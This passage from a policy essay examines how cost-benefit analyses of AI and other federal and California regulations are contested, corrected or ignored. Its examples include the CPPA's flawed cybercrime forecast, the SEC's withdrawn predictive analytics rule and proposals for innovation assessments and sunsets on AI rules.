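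Lawsuits can also make analyses less candid, because an official who admits in writing that an estimate is a guess gives opponents something to quote in court. *Business Roundtable* limits the temptation to stay silent, since the SEC lost partly for failing to explain what it had left out. But an agency worried about being sued may still bury its doubts in hundreds of pages.

### California's rules on automated decisions

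Perhaps the fullest contest over the economics of an American AI rule took place in California. In November 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed regulations that would require businesses to conduct cybersecurity audits and to write risk assessments before certain uses of personal data. The regulations would also give people the right to opt out of automated decision-making and to learn how it had affected them.

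California law requires a standardised regulatory impact assessment for any regulation with an economic impact above $50 million in a year. The California Privacy Protection Agency hired economists to prepare one. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2024), Behnke, Chang and colleagues expected businesses to spend $3.5 billion in the first year. The agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) divides this into $2 billion for audits, $835 million for the rules on automated decisions, $207 million for risk assessments and $369 million for changes to existing rules. It estimates the benefits at $1.5 billion in 2027, rising to $66 billion in 2036.

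All of those benefits came from a fall in cybercrime, which the agency attributed to the audits and risk assessments. The agency put a dollar figure on the cost of the rules on automated decisions but not on their benefits, which it described in words as more control over personal data and less discrimination. State law doesn't require more than that, but the package's large net benefit doesn't help a reader judge whether the AI rules are worth $835 million.

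The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) hired two consultants to check the assessment. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, found a mistake in its cybercrime forecast. Losses from corporate data breaches had grown by roughly 529%, or about sixfold, between 2016 and 2023. The assessment's economists divided 529% by eight years to get 66% a year, then compounded that rate, which multiplies losses more than 700 times by 2036. But there were only seven years of growth, and the compound rate that matches the increase is 30% a year. At that rate, losses multiply about 30 times by 2036.

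The agency had then multiplied all reported losses by five, because the FBI had found that victims report only 20% of ransomware attacks, and assumed that the regulations would prevent 12.6% of the total. A reader can follow the correction through these steps:

| Estimate for 2036 | Agency | Corrected growth | Corrected growth, no allowance for unreported crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported losses | $105.2 billion | $9.2 billion | $9.2 billion |
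| All losses | About $523 billion | $46 billion | $9.2 billion |
| Benefit of the rules | $66 billion | $5.8 billion | $1.2 billion |

The error accounts for more than 90% of the benefit in 2036, but the corrected benefit of $5.8 billion would still be well above the $1 billion or so a year that the agency expected the regulations to cost on average. In the last column, benefits and costs are about equal. Genest and Williams also had good reason to question the multiplier, since ransomware made up only 1% of reported losses.

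They also doubted the 12.6% figure. The agency had taken it from an IBM report on what makes data breaches more expensive, such as a shortage of security staff, and the regulations don't directly address most of those causes. They also found the baseline inconsistent. When counting the costs of risk assessments, the agency assumed that existing law already required most of the changes businesses would make, but when counting the benefits, it credited the savings to the new regulations.

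Their own claims about costs were much vaguer. They argued that AI might add $400 billion a year to California's economy by 2036, so stifling "even a small fraction" of automated decision-making would cost tens of billions. They gave no evidence of how much of it the regulations would stifle.

The California Department of Finance (2024), which had no commercial interest at stake, had already reviewed the assessment. Its letter generally accepted the method but asked why investment would fall by 5.5% in 2027, which the rulemaking agency had called a small effect, and then end up almost 36% higher by 2036. It also pointed out that the agency's percentages implied state revenue of about $2 trillion, roughly ten times the real figure. It did not mention the error in the growth rates, which CalChamber's consultants reported six weeks later.

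### What changed in California

In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency published a much narrower text, and its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lists the changes. The agency removed references to artificial intelligence and limited the rights over automated decisions to significant decisions, such as hiring. It narrowed the definition of automated decision-making to exclude tools that merely assist a human decision-maker, dropped separate duties for behavioural advertising and for training the technology, and gave businesses more time to comply. The board adopted this version in July.

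The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, which an official signed in August 2025, contains the new estimates.

| | First estimate (2024) | Final estimate (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over ten years | About $10 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Benefits over ten years | About $186 billion | $282 billion |
| Benefits in the last year | $66 billion (2036) | $111 billion (2037) |
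| Largest loss of jobs | 126,000 (2030) | 92,000 (2028) |
| Jobs gained in the last year | 241,000 | 358,000 |

The cost fell by half, as one would expect from a narrower rule, but the benefits rose by half. The main reason seems to be that the ten-year period now ends in 2037 instead of 2036, which adds another year of fast growth in cybercrime. The original forecast would reach close to $111 billion if it ran for one more year, so the agency seems to have kept growth rates like those the consultants had disputed. With the consultants' rates and the agency's other assumptions, the benefit in 2037 would be about $7 billion.

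The comparison with alternatives also looks wrong. The agency lists an apparently milder alternative that would cost $7.8 billion, more than the rule itself, and a stricter one with benefits of $186 billion, less than the rule's. Those figures seem to come from the 2024 analysis of the broader proposal, so using them to compare the final rule with its alternatives would be misleading.

Critics therefore seem to have changed the rule without correcting the estimate. The agency says public comments led it to limit the regulations to significant decisions and allow more time to comply. Tom Kemp, its executive director, linked the lower cost to the final changes, according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules*. But the agency mostly justified the narrower text as simpler for businesses and closer to other states' laws, and neither reason addresses the criticism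 of its economic analysis.

CalChamber's main objections were also legal. Of its five complaints, it listed the claim that the agency had underestimated costs last, after its argument that the agency had exceeded its powers. In its formal comment, CalChamber (2025) asked the agency to remove the provisions on AI, advertising and training and to cover only significant decisions made without human involvement. The agency did much of this three months later. Governor Newsom and about two dozen legislators also pressed the agency for changes that spring, so it is impossible to tell how much the economic criticism mattered.

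The published figures helped people argue about the rules. One opponent cited the assessment's count of more than 52,000 affected businesses in a letter asking the California Privacy Protection Agency to withdraw the rules. The letter, which the agency released with the other comments, used the analysis but didn't test any of its assumptions.

Consumer and labour groups criticised the agency for paring down the final rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *California privacy agency adopts automated tech cyber rules*. After the vote, CalChamber (2025) called the economic analysis "paper-thin" and complained that Californians deserved to know how the agency had produced it. But the agency had published enough for CalChamber's own consultants to recalculate the forecast.

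### The SEC's proposal on predictive analytics

The SEC's attempt to regulate AI in finance drew similar criticism. In July 2023 it proposed requiring stockbrokers and investment advisers to eliminate conflicts of interest in the technology they use to influence customers, or to neutralise the effect of those conflicts. One concern was a trading app that predicts what will make customers trade more often, which can earn the firm money at the customers' expense.

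Trade associations objected that the SEC had defined the technology so broadly that the rule might cover ordinary spreadsheets. If so, the SEC had undercounted the systems firms would have to examine. They also argued that the agency had not shown why existing rules were inadequate, or counted what investors would lose if firms gave up useful tools. The SEC had acknowledged that it could not quantify many of the effects. After *Business Roundtable*, these objections were also a warning that the industry might sue.

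By mid-2024 the SEC was planning to publish a revised proposal, which suggests that the comments had some effect, but it never did. In June 2025, under a new chairman, it withdrew the original proposal along with 13 others, saying only that it did not intend to adopt them. The change of administration is enough to explain the withdrawal, so it doesn't show whether the critics were right about the economics.

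### Who takes part

Businesses comment on federal rules far more than anyone else. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee examined nearly 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules. Businesses and their associations sent more than half of the comments, and agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted but not in the direction others wanted. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry sent about 81% of the comments and public-interest groups about 4%.

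Meetings with OIRA are similarly lopsided. The Center for Progressive Reform found that about 65% of the outsiders who attended them between 2001 and 2011 represented industry and 12% represented public-interest groups. The center wants stricter regulation, but it took its figures from OIRA's records.

These counts don't measure the quality of the arguments. Companies know more about their own costs than anyone else, so an agency needs to hear from them. A critic with a stake in the outcome can still be right, as CalChamber's consultants were about the growth rates. Once they published the correction, anyone could use it.

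Companies pay economists to find costs that an agency has missed and benefits that it has exaggerated. Few people are paid to look for exaggerated costs and missed benefits, so those errors are more likely to go unchallenged. Consumer groups do comment, and *Comments of Consumer Reports* (Gedye, Higginbotham and colleagues, 2025) responded to California's proposal. But estimating how much discrimination the rules on automated decisions would prevent requires data that businesses hold on thousands of their hiring and lending decisions.

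### Contesting the probability of an AI catastrophe

Developers have a similar advantage in disputes about catastrophic risk. They know how their most advanced models perform in tests of dangerous capabilities, how often safeguards fail, and what they plan to build next. An outside biologist can judge whether a published test is realistic but can't examine tests a company keeps private. Developers also have a financial interest in rules that burden them lightly or burden smaller rivals more.

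American courts have long held that an agency must disclose the important technical data behind a proposed rule so that people can comment on it. But the law also protects trade secrets, which may include a company's test results. If BIS had adopted its reporting rule, it would have collected much of the relevant evidence, but confidentiality rules would have kept most of it from the public. Officials could then have based a risk estimate on results that only they and the developers had seen.

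Some outsiders can get closer to the evidence. Researchers can test models whose weights are public, though these may lag behind the best private ones. Governments and independent evaluators sometimes test private models before release, usually on terms agreed with the developer. Employees may know of problems their company hasn't disclosed, and California's SB 53 protects some of them if they report a catastrophic risk.

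An agency could widen this group without publishing everything. When the Federal Communications Commission reviews a merger, it often lets opponents' lawyers and outside experts read confidential documents if they promise not to share them. An AI regulator could do the same for independent scientists and publish their conclusions. It would have to choose the experts fairly. This would work less well for instructions that could help someone build a weapon.

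People without inside access can still dispute the costs and the death toll in a published break-even analysis. Neither they nor the developers can convincingly show that the true probability of the disaster is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100,000.

Supporters of disclosure answer complaints about unequal access by arguing that nobody can contest an assumption the agency never publishes. Keeping it private doesn't make the contest fairer, because companies with lobbyists may learn it anyway, while a university researcher or a small charity can't. CalChamber's consultants needed only the agency's published figures and a calculator to find the error in the cybercrime forecast, and a graduate student could have found it too.

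The reply doesn't answer Sinden's objection that emphasising numbers favours whoever can afford experts. If officials give more weight to an economist's estimate of lost sales than to a tenant's account of how software rejected her application, requiring more numbers may increase that advantage. Publication lets both of them object, but officials may not listen to the tenant until someone pays for an economist to support her case.

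## Whether published analysis corrects decisions

The transparency defence also requires that challenges lead agencies to correct their decisions, or at least expose errors. Too few AI rules have gone through the process to test this, but economists have studied decades of American rules on pollution, health and safety. They found many incomplete analyses and little firm evidence that the analyses changed what agencies did.

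### How complete the analyses are

In *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?* (2007), Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley (not Susan Dudley, the former head of OIRA) scored 74 analyses that the EPA wrote between 1982 and 1999. They used yes-or-no questions drawn from the executive orders and OMB's guidelines, such as whether the EPA had put a dollar figure on any of the benefits.

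The EPA gave a dollar figure for at least some costs in every analysis, but for benefits in only about half. In 69% of the analyses it calculated no net benefits. Missing data can't explain all of these omissions, because in 16 of the 39 analyses where the EPA valued some costs and some benefits, it never subtracted one from the other. In two other analyses, officials counted the lives a rule would save but didn't put a dollar value on them, although they only had to multiply by the value of a statistical life.

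The EPA stated its discount rate in only about three-quarters of the analyses. Readers of the rest couldn't redo the arithmetic the way Burnett and Hahn did for arsenic, unless all the effects fell in one year. Fourteen analyses examined no alternatives. The share that gave dollar costs for alternatives fell from 78% under Reagan to 43% under Clinton, even though Clinton's order was meant to make the process more open. Overall, Hahn and Dudley found no clear trend in quality.

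The scoring method records whether an analysis includes a figure, not whether the figure is right. The EPA's analysis of its ozone standard scored very well, even though the agency had ignored the fact that ozone blocks some ultraviolet radiation. A low score can also be unfair, because the benefits of some rules, such as disclosure requirements for companies, are very hard to quantify.

Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, also tried to judge quality. For *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, nine people scored the analysis of every economically significant rule that agencies proposed that year from 0 to 5. They chose proposals because analysis has the best chance of affecting a decision early on. Quality varied widely, and the average was not high, though it was somewhat better than in earlier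 scorecards. Only a minority of the proposals contained evidence that the agency had used its analysis in a significant decision. Agencies with better analyses were more likely to have used them. Good analysis may persuade officials, or officials who care about evidence may both commission better work and read it.

In fiscal year 2023, executive agencies issued 58 major rules and gave monetary estimates of both costs and benefits for 19 of them (33%), according to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations*. They gave monetary estimates of only the costs for ten others and only the benefits for one. About half of the 58 involved transfers, such as Medicare payments, which agencies often don't analyse in this way. OMB lists privacy protection and effects on foreign affairs among the benefits that agencies have long struggled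 to quantify, and many AI rules aim at one or the other.

### Whether analysis changes rules

An incomplete analysis might still improve a rule. In *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, Hahn and Tetlock (2008) reviewed the research and found little compelling evidence of a large overall effect, though they could not rule one out.

The most favourable evidence came from Richard Morgenstern, who asked EPA economists about 12 environmental rules they had worked on. All of them believed that analysis had improved the rule. They reported that it had lowered costs in all 12 cases and raised benefits in five. But they were judging their own work, and some said the analysis had settled details, such as how strict the rule should be, without changing how the agency saw the problem.

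Scott Farrow took 69 rules that agencies proposed between 1967 and 1991 and compared those the government rejected with those it adopted. If reviewers were using the analyses to weed out wasteful rules, the rejected ones should have cost far more for each life saved, but they cost only slightly more. This is a weak test of President Reagan's 1981 order requiring analyses of major rules, because the period begins 14 years before the order.

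Across 79 rules, most of them from a data set by the economist John Morrall, the cost per life saved ranged from $100,000 for childproof lighters to over $100 billion for a rule on solid waste. The spread widened after 1986. If critics regularly used published figures to embarrass agencies into abandoning their worst rules, the spread should have narrowed, although some statutes leave an agency little choice.

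The best example of a rule that analysis changed is the phase-out of lead in petrol. President Reagan's officials came into office in 1981 intending to scrap it. The EPA's analysts then found that lead did much more harm than anyone had thought, mainly by raising adults' blood pressure. They estimated that a tighter limit would prevent more than $18 billion of harm and cost less than $2 billion. The administration adopted a much stricter rule than the one it had inherited. Christopher DeMuth, who oversaw OMB's review of the rule, said the analysis "persuaded everyone". The analysts also found that letting refiners bank early reductions for later use could save them another $200 million.

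The analysis of lead and the ones Morgenstern's economists described changed the minds of people inside the government. This fits Posner's idea of analysis as a tool for the president and Sunstein's idea that it helps officials think more clearly. It is weaker support for the claim that outsiders correct decisions. None of these studies measured how often a published criticism led an agency to change a rule.

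Hahn and Tetlock still favour the requirement, partly because it may stop agencies from proposing rules that would look foolish once analysed. A study of proposed rules can't detect the ones that officials dropped beforehand. The requirement is also cheap. Analysing a major rule and reviewing the analysis costs about $720,000, or roughly $72 million a year for 100 rules, so preventing a single billion-dollar mistake would pay for more than a decade of analysis. Hahn and Tetlock admit that they can't prove the requirement has prevented one.

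### Comparing forecasts with results

Publication could also improve later decisions, if someone checked which estimates had been right. Winston Harrington, Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecasts with results for 28 rules. They concluded that agencies often overestimate costs, because firms find cheaper ways to comply, and suggested that agencies overestimate benefits too. In 2005, OMB looked at 47 rules and found that agencies were much more likely to overestimate benefits than to underestimate them, and slightly more likely to overestimate costs.

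Individual errors were large. The forecast for a 1987 workplace rule on formaldehyde overstated the benefits at least tenfold and the costs twofold. For a 1977 rule on a pesticide used on grapes, the EPA got the benefits right but put the costs 20 times too high. Harrington later showed that adding or removing a few rules could drastically change OMB's overall result, so nobody can safely apply a standard correction to the next forecast.

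Few such comparisons exist. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, reviewed later studies of the economic merit of past federal rules and found only five rules with the evidence he wanted, all from the road safety agency. Hahn and Tetlock blame the shortage on a lack of data and money, and on most agencies' lack of interest. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* gives the same explanation almost a decade later.

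### The objection that the choice comes first

In 2009 the law professor Wendy Wagner published a study of the Clean Air Interstate Rule, the EPA's 2005 plan to reduce power station pollution that blows across state lines. In its title, she described the agency's analysis as "advocacy dressed up as policy analysis". She argued that agencies often write these documents to defend choices they have already made, and in a form that few outsiders can check, which could explain why the analysis might have so little effect.

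An agency has an incentive to do this because it has to get the rule past OIRA and then win in court, and an honest account of a better alternative would help its opponents. Hahn and Dudley's scores are consistent with her view. In 60 of the analyses they examined, the EPA had considered an alternative and put a dollar figure on some costs. In 11 of those 60, it gave no costs for the alternatives, although it had already developed cost models for the industries concerned.

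If Wagner is right, a critic can refute a figure without affecting the decision, because officials never relied on it. Something like this may have happened in California, where the privacy agency narrowed its rules but apparently kept the forecast that critics had faulted in detail. A federal court found the Clean Air Interstate Rule unlawful in 2008 because the EPA's trading scheme didn't fit the Clean Air Act, not because of the economics.

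The lead rule shows that analysis doesn't always come too late. Even when officials write an analysis to defend a choice, it commits them to claims that opponents can challenge. CEPS and CalChamber's consultants both found mistakes in other people's arguments by following published arithmetic. But critics can do this only for the options the agency analysed, which may not include the best one. Agencies could reduce this problem by publishing a rough comparison of the options before choosing one.

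### When an agency stops valuing the benefits

An administration that dislikes the results of an analysis can also change what goes into it. In its January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, because it thought the old figures implied more certainty than the evidence justified.

Sinden had made a similar complaint about the arsenic figures. But an agency can deal with false precision by publishing a range, which Circular A-4 already asks for. The EPA also continued to estimate companies' costs in dollars, although cost forecasts can be badly wrong too. Its air rules will now report those costs in dollars and the public's benefits only in tons of pollution.

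*The New York Times* ran a headline saying the EPA had valued human life at zero dollars, and a law professor called the agency's position nihilistic. A legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) argues that these critics exaggerated the effect on the law. Congress told the EPA to set limits like those in the turbine rule according to the best proven technology, taking its cost into account. A federal appeals court held in 1973 that this doesn't require a quantified comparison of costs and benefits. The EPA expected the turbine rule to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by only 15 to 296 tons in 2032, so putting a dollar value on the benefits would probably have made little difference to the case for the rule. The commentary accepts that the change could matter for the agency's wider priorities.

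An agency can also leave a benefit out of the total without declaring it worthless. The EPA still publishes the tons of pollution, so a health economist can multiply them by an independent estimate of the harm each ton does. But the agency hasn't committed itself to the resulting figure.

OIRA could have insisted on a dollar value. An article from the Cato Institute points out that OIRA must both make sure agencies base their decisions on analysis and control agencies on the president's behalf. It can't easily do both when the president's appointees want to stop publishing a number. Since nobody can sue to enforce Executive Order 12866, the requirement is weakest when the president doesn't want the results.

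### A budget that counts only costs

Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed on 31 January 2025, deliberately leaves out benefits. An agency that wants to issue a new rule must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the total cost of new rules in fiscal 2025, minus the savings from repeals, had to be well below zero. The benefits lost when a rule is repealed don't count against the savings.

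Suppose the agency in the invented example repealed its rule on safety devices, which costs makers $200 million a year and prevents 20 deaths.

| Effect of the repeal each year | In a full analysis | In the cost budget |
|---|---|---|
| Money the makers save | $200 million | $200 million |
| Deaths the rule would have prevented | 20, valued at $260 million | Not counted |
| Result | Loss of $60 million | Saving of $200 million |

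Under the budget, Executive Order 12866 still requires a full analysis of an economically significant repeal, which should include the lost benefits. But an agency with a quota to meet has less reason to look hard for those benefits.

The government's *Regulatory Reform Report* for fiscal 2025 counts 646 deregulatory actions and five significant regulatory ones, a ratio of 129 to 1. Only 218 of the 646 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, and counting only those lowers the ratio to about 43 to 1. The others include the end of the rule that airline passengers take off their shoes at security, permission to import fresh pineapples from Indonesia, and dozens of entries on grazing permits in national forests. The report lists each action's title and reference number but doesn't estimate its savings or the benefits given up, so readers can use the count to judge how active the agencies were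 but not whether the public is better off.

Repeals often get less analysis than the rules they remove. Under the Trump administration, OMB told agencies to skip public comment when repealing rules they consider unlawful on their face, and the Commerce Department dropped its limits on AI chips in a press release. When the health department proposed to end model cards for medical software, it counted the savings and expected no loss to doctors. The European Commission likewise proposed to postpone parts of the AI Act without a full impact assessment, and the Parliament and the Council then adopted a delay.

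Courts can sometimes hold an agency to its earlier figures. In 1981 the road safety agency repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court overturned the repeal in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. That omission was hard to excuse because officials had earlier estimated that the original requirement would prevent thousands of deaths a year.

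### What this means for AI catastrophes

If an agency adopts an AI rule without estimating the harm it prevents, later challengers have no agency estimate to use. This would have been true of BIS's reporting rule if BIS had adopted it.

If officials follow the EPA's example and leave out every benefit they can't estimate with confidence, a rule meant to prevent an AI catastrophe will always appear to have costs but no benefits. Under Executive Order 14192, the agency would then have to offset those costs unless it could use the order's national security exemption.

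A break-even calculation would keep the benefit in the analysis, but it can't show whether the rule provides enough protection to justify its cost. After-the-fact review can't show this either. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 and a rule removes 8% of that risk. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 99.0% without the rule and 99.1% with it. A decade without a disaster would be almost no evidence that the rule had worked, or that it had been unnecessary. Reviewers could still compare actual costs with the forecast and find out whether officials ever acted on the reports they received.

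### The proposal for innovation assessments and sunsets

In late 2025, the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that wants lighter regulation, sent the White House science office its *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*. The comments ask OMB to revise Circular A-4 so that agencies must assess how each AI rule affects innovation, including whether new firms can enter the market, how companies compete over time and how well the United States competes with other countries. The centre also wants Congress to require every new AI regulation to have either an expiry date or a periodic review of whether its benefits still exceed its costs.

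An innovation assessment would fill a gap in the published analysis. In the break-even example for the reporting rule, $1 billion in lost innovation mattered far more than the paperwork, but BIS published no estimate of lost innovation. If an agency had to publish one, both companies and people who think the industry exaggerates could dispute it.

The centre's list includes no matching requirement to estimate the harm a rule prevents. The existing circular already tells agencies to estimate benefits, but they often don't, and a new requirement covering only costs would widen the gap. Estimates of lost innovation are also speculative. If an agency guesses at the products companies might have invented but not at the disasters they might have caused, its analysis will be biased against the rule.

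The periodic review would come closer to requiring an estimate of avoided harm, because nobody can tell whether benefits exceed costs without estimating both. But the centre doesn't explain how to value a catastrophe that hasn't happened, or what reviewers should conclude if they can't. With a sunset, that uncertainty would count against the rule, since it would lapse unless officials justified renewing it. In 2021 the federal health department issued a regulation under which its rules would have expired if it didn't review them in time, but it withdrew the regulation in 2022, before there were any results to judge. Agencies have gone back to study so few of their past rules that many might lapse because nobody had reviewed them.

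The centre argues more broadly that the government should wait and learn from experience, because regulating a technology before understanding it may lock in a bad rule. Its main precedent is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, in which Congress barred most passenger safety rules for years unless a serious accident happened, and required companies to warn their passengers instead. The centre credits this restraint with helping the industry grow. But those passengers had agreed to the risk, and a crash would have killed only a few people. An AI catastrophe could be the first serious accident, and most of its victims would never have agreed to the risk.

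To support waiting, the centre cites a 1974 paper in which the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that uncertainty is a reason to hesitate before destroying a landscape that can't be restored. Applied to AI, their reasoning favours whichever course is easier to undo. Nobody could reverse a disaster that killed a million people. Rules can outlast their usefulness, as the centre warns, but President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order within hours of taking office.

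The centre's own recommendations would also be exempt from the analysis it wants for rules, because Congress doesn't have to analyse its own bills. The centre asks Congress to override state laws on how companies develop and test AI models, arguing that "safety protocols, disclosures, and audits have little correlation to safety", but gives no evidence for this. Its proposal for analysing rules would be fairer if agencies had to estimate both the lost innovation and the avoided harm, at least as a break-even figure, and if they had to do the same when they repeal, delay or stop enforcing an AI rule.
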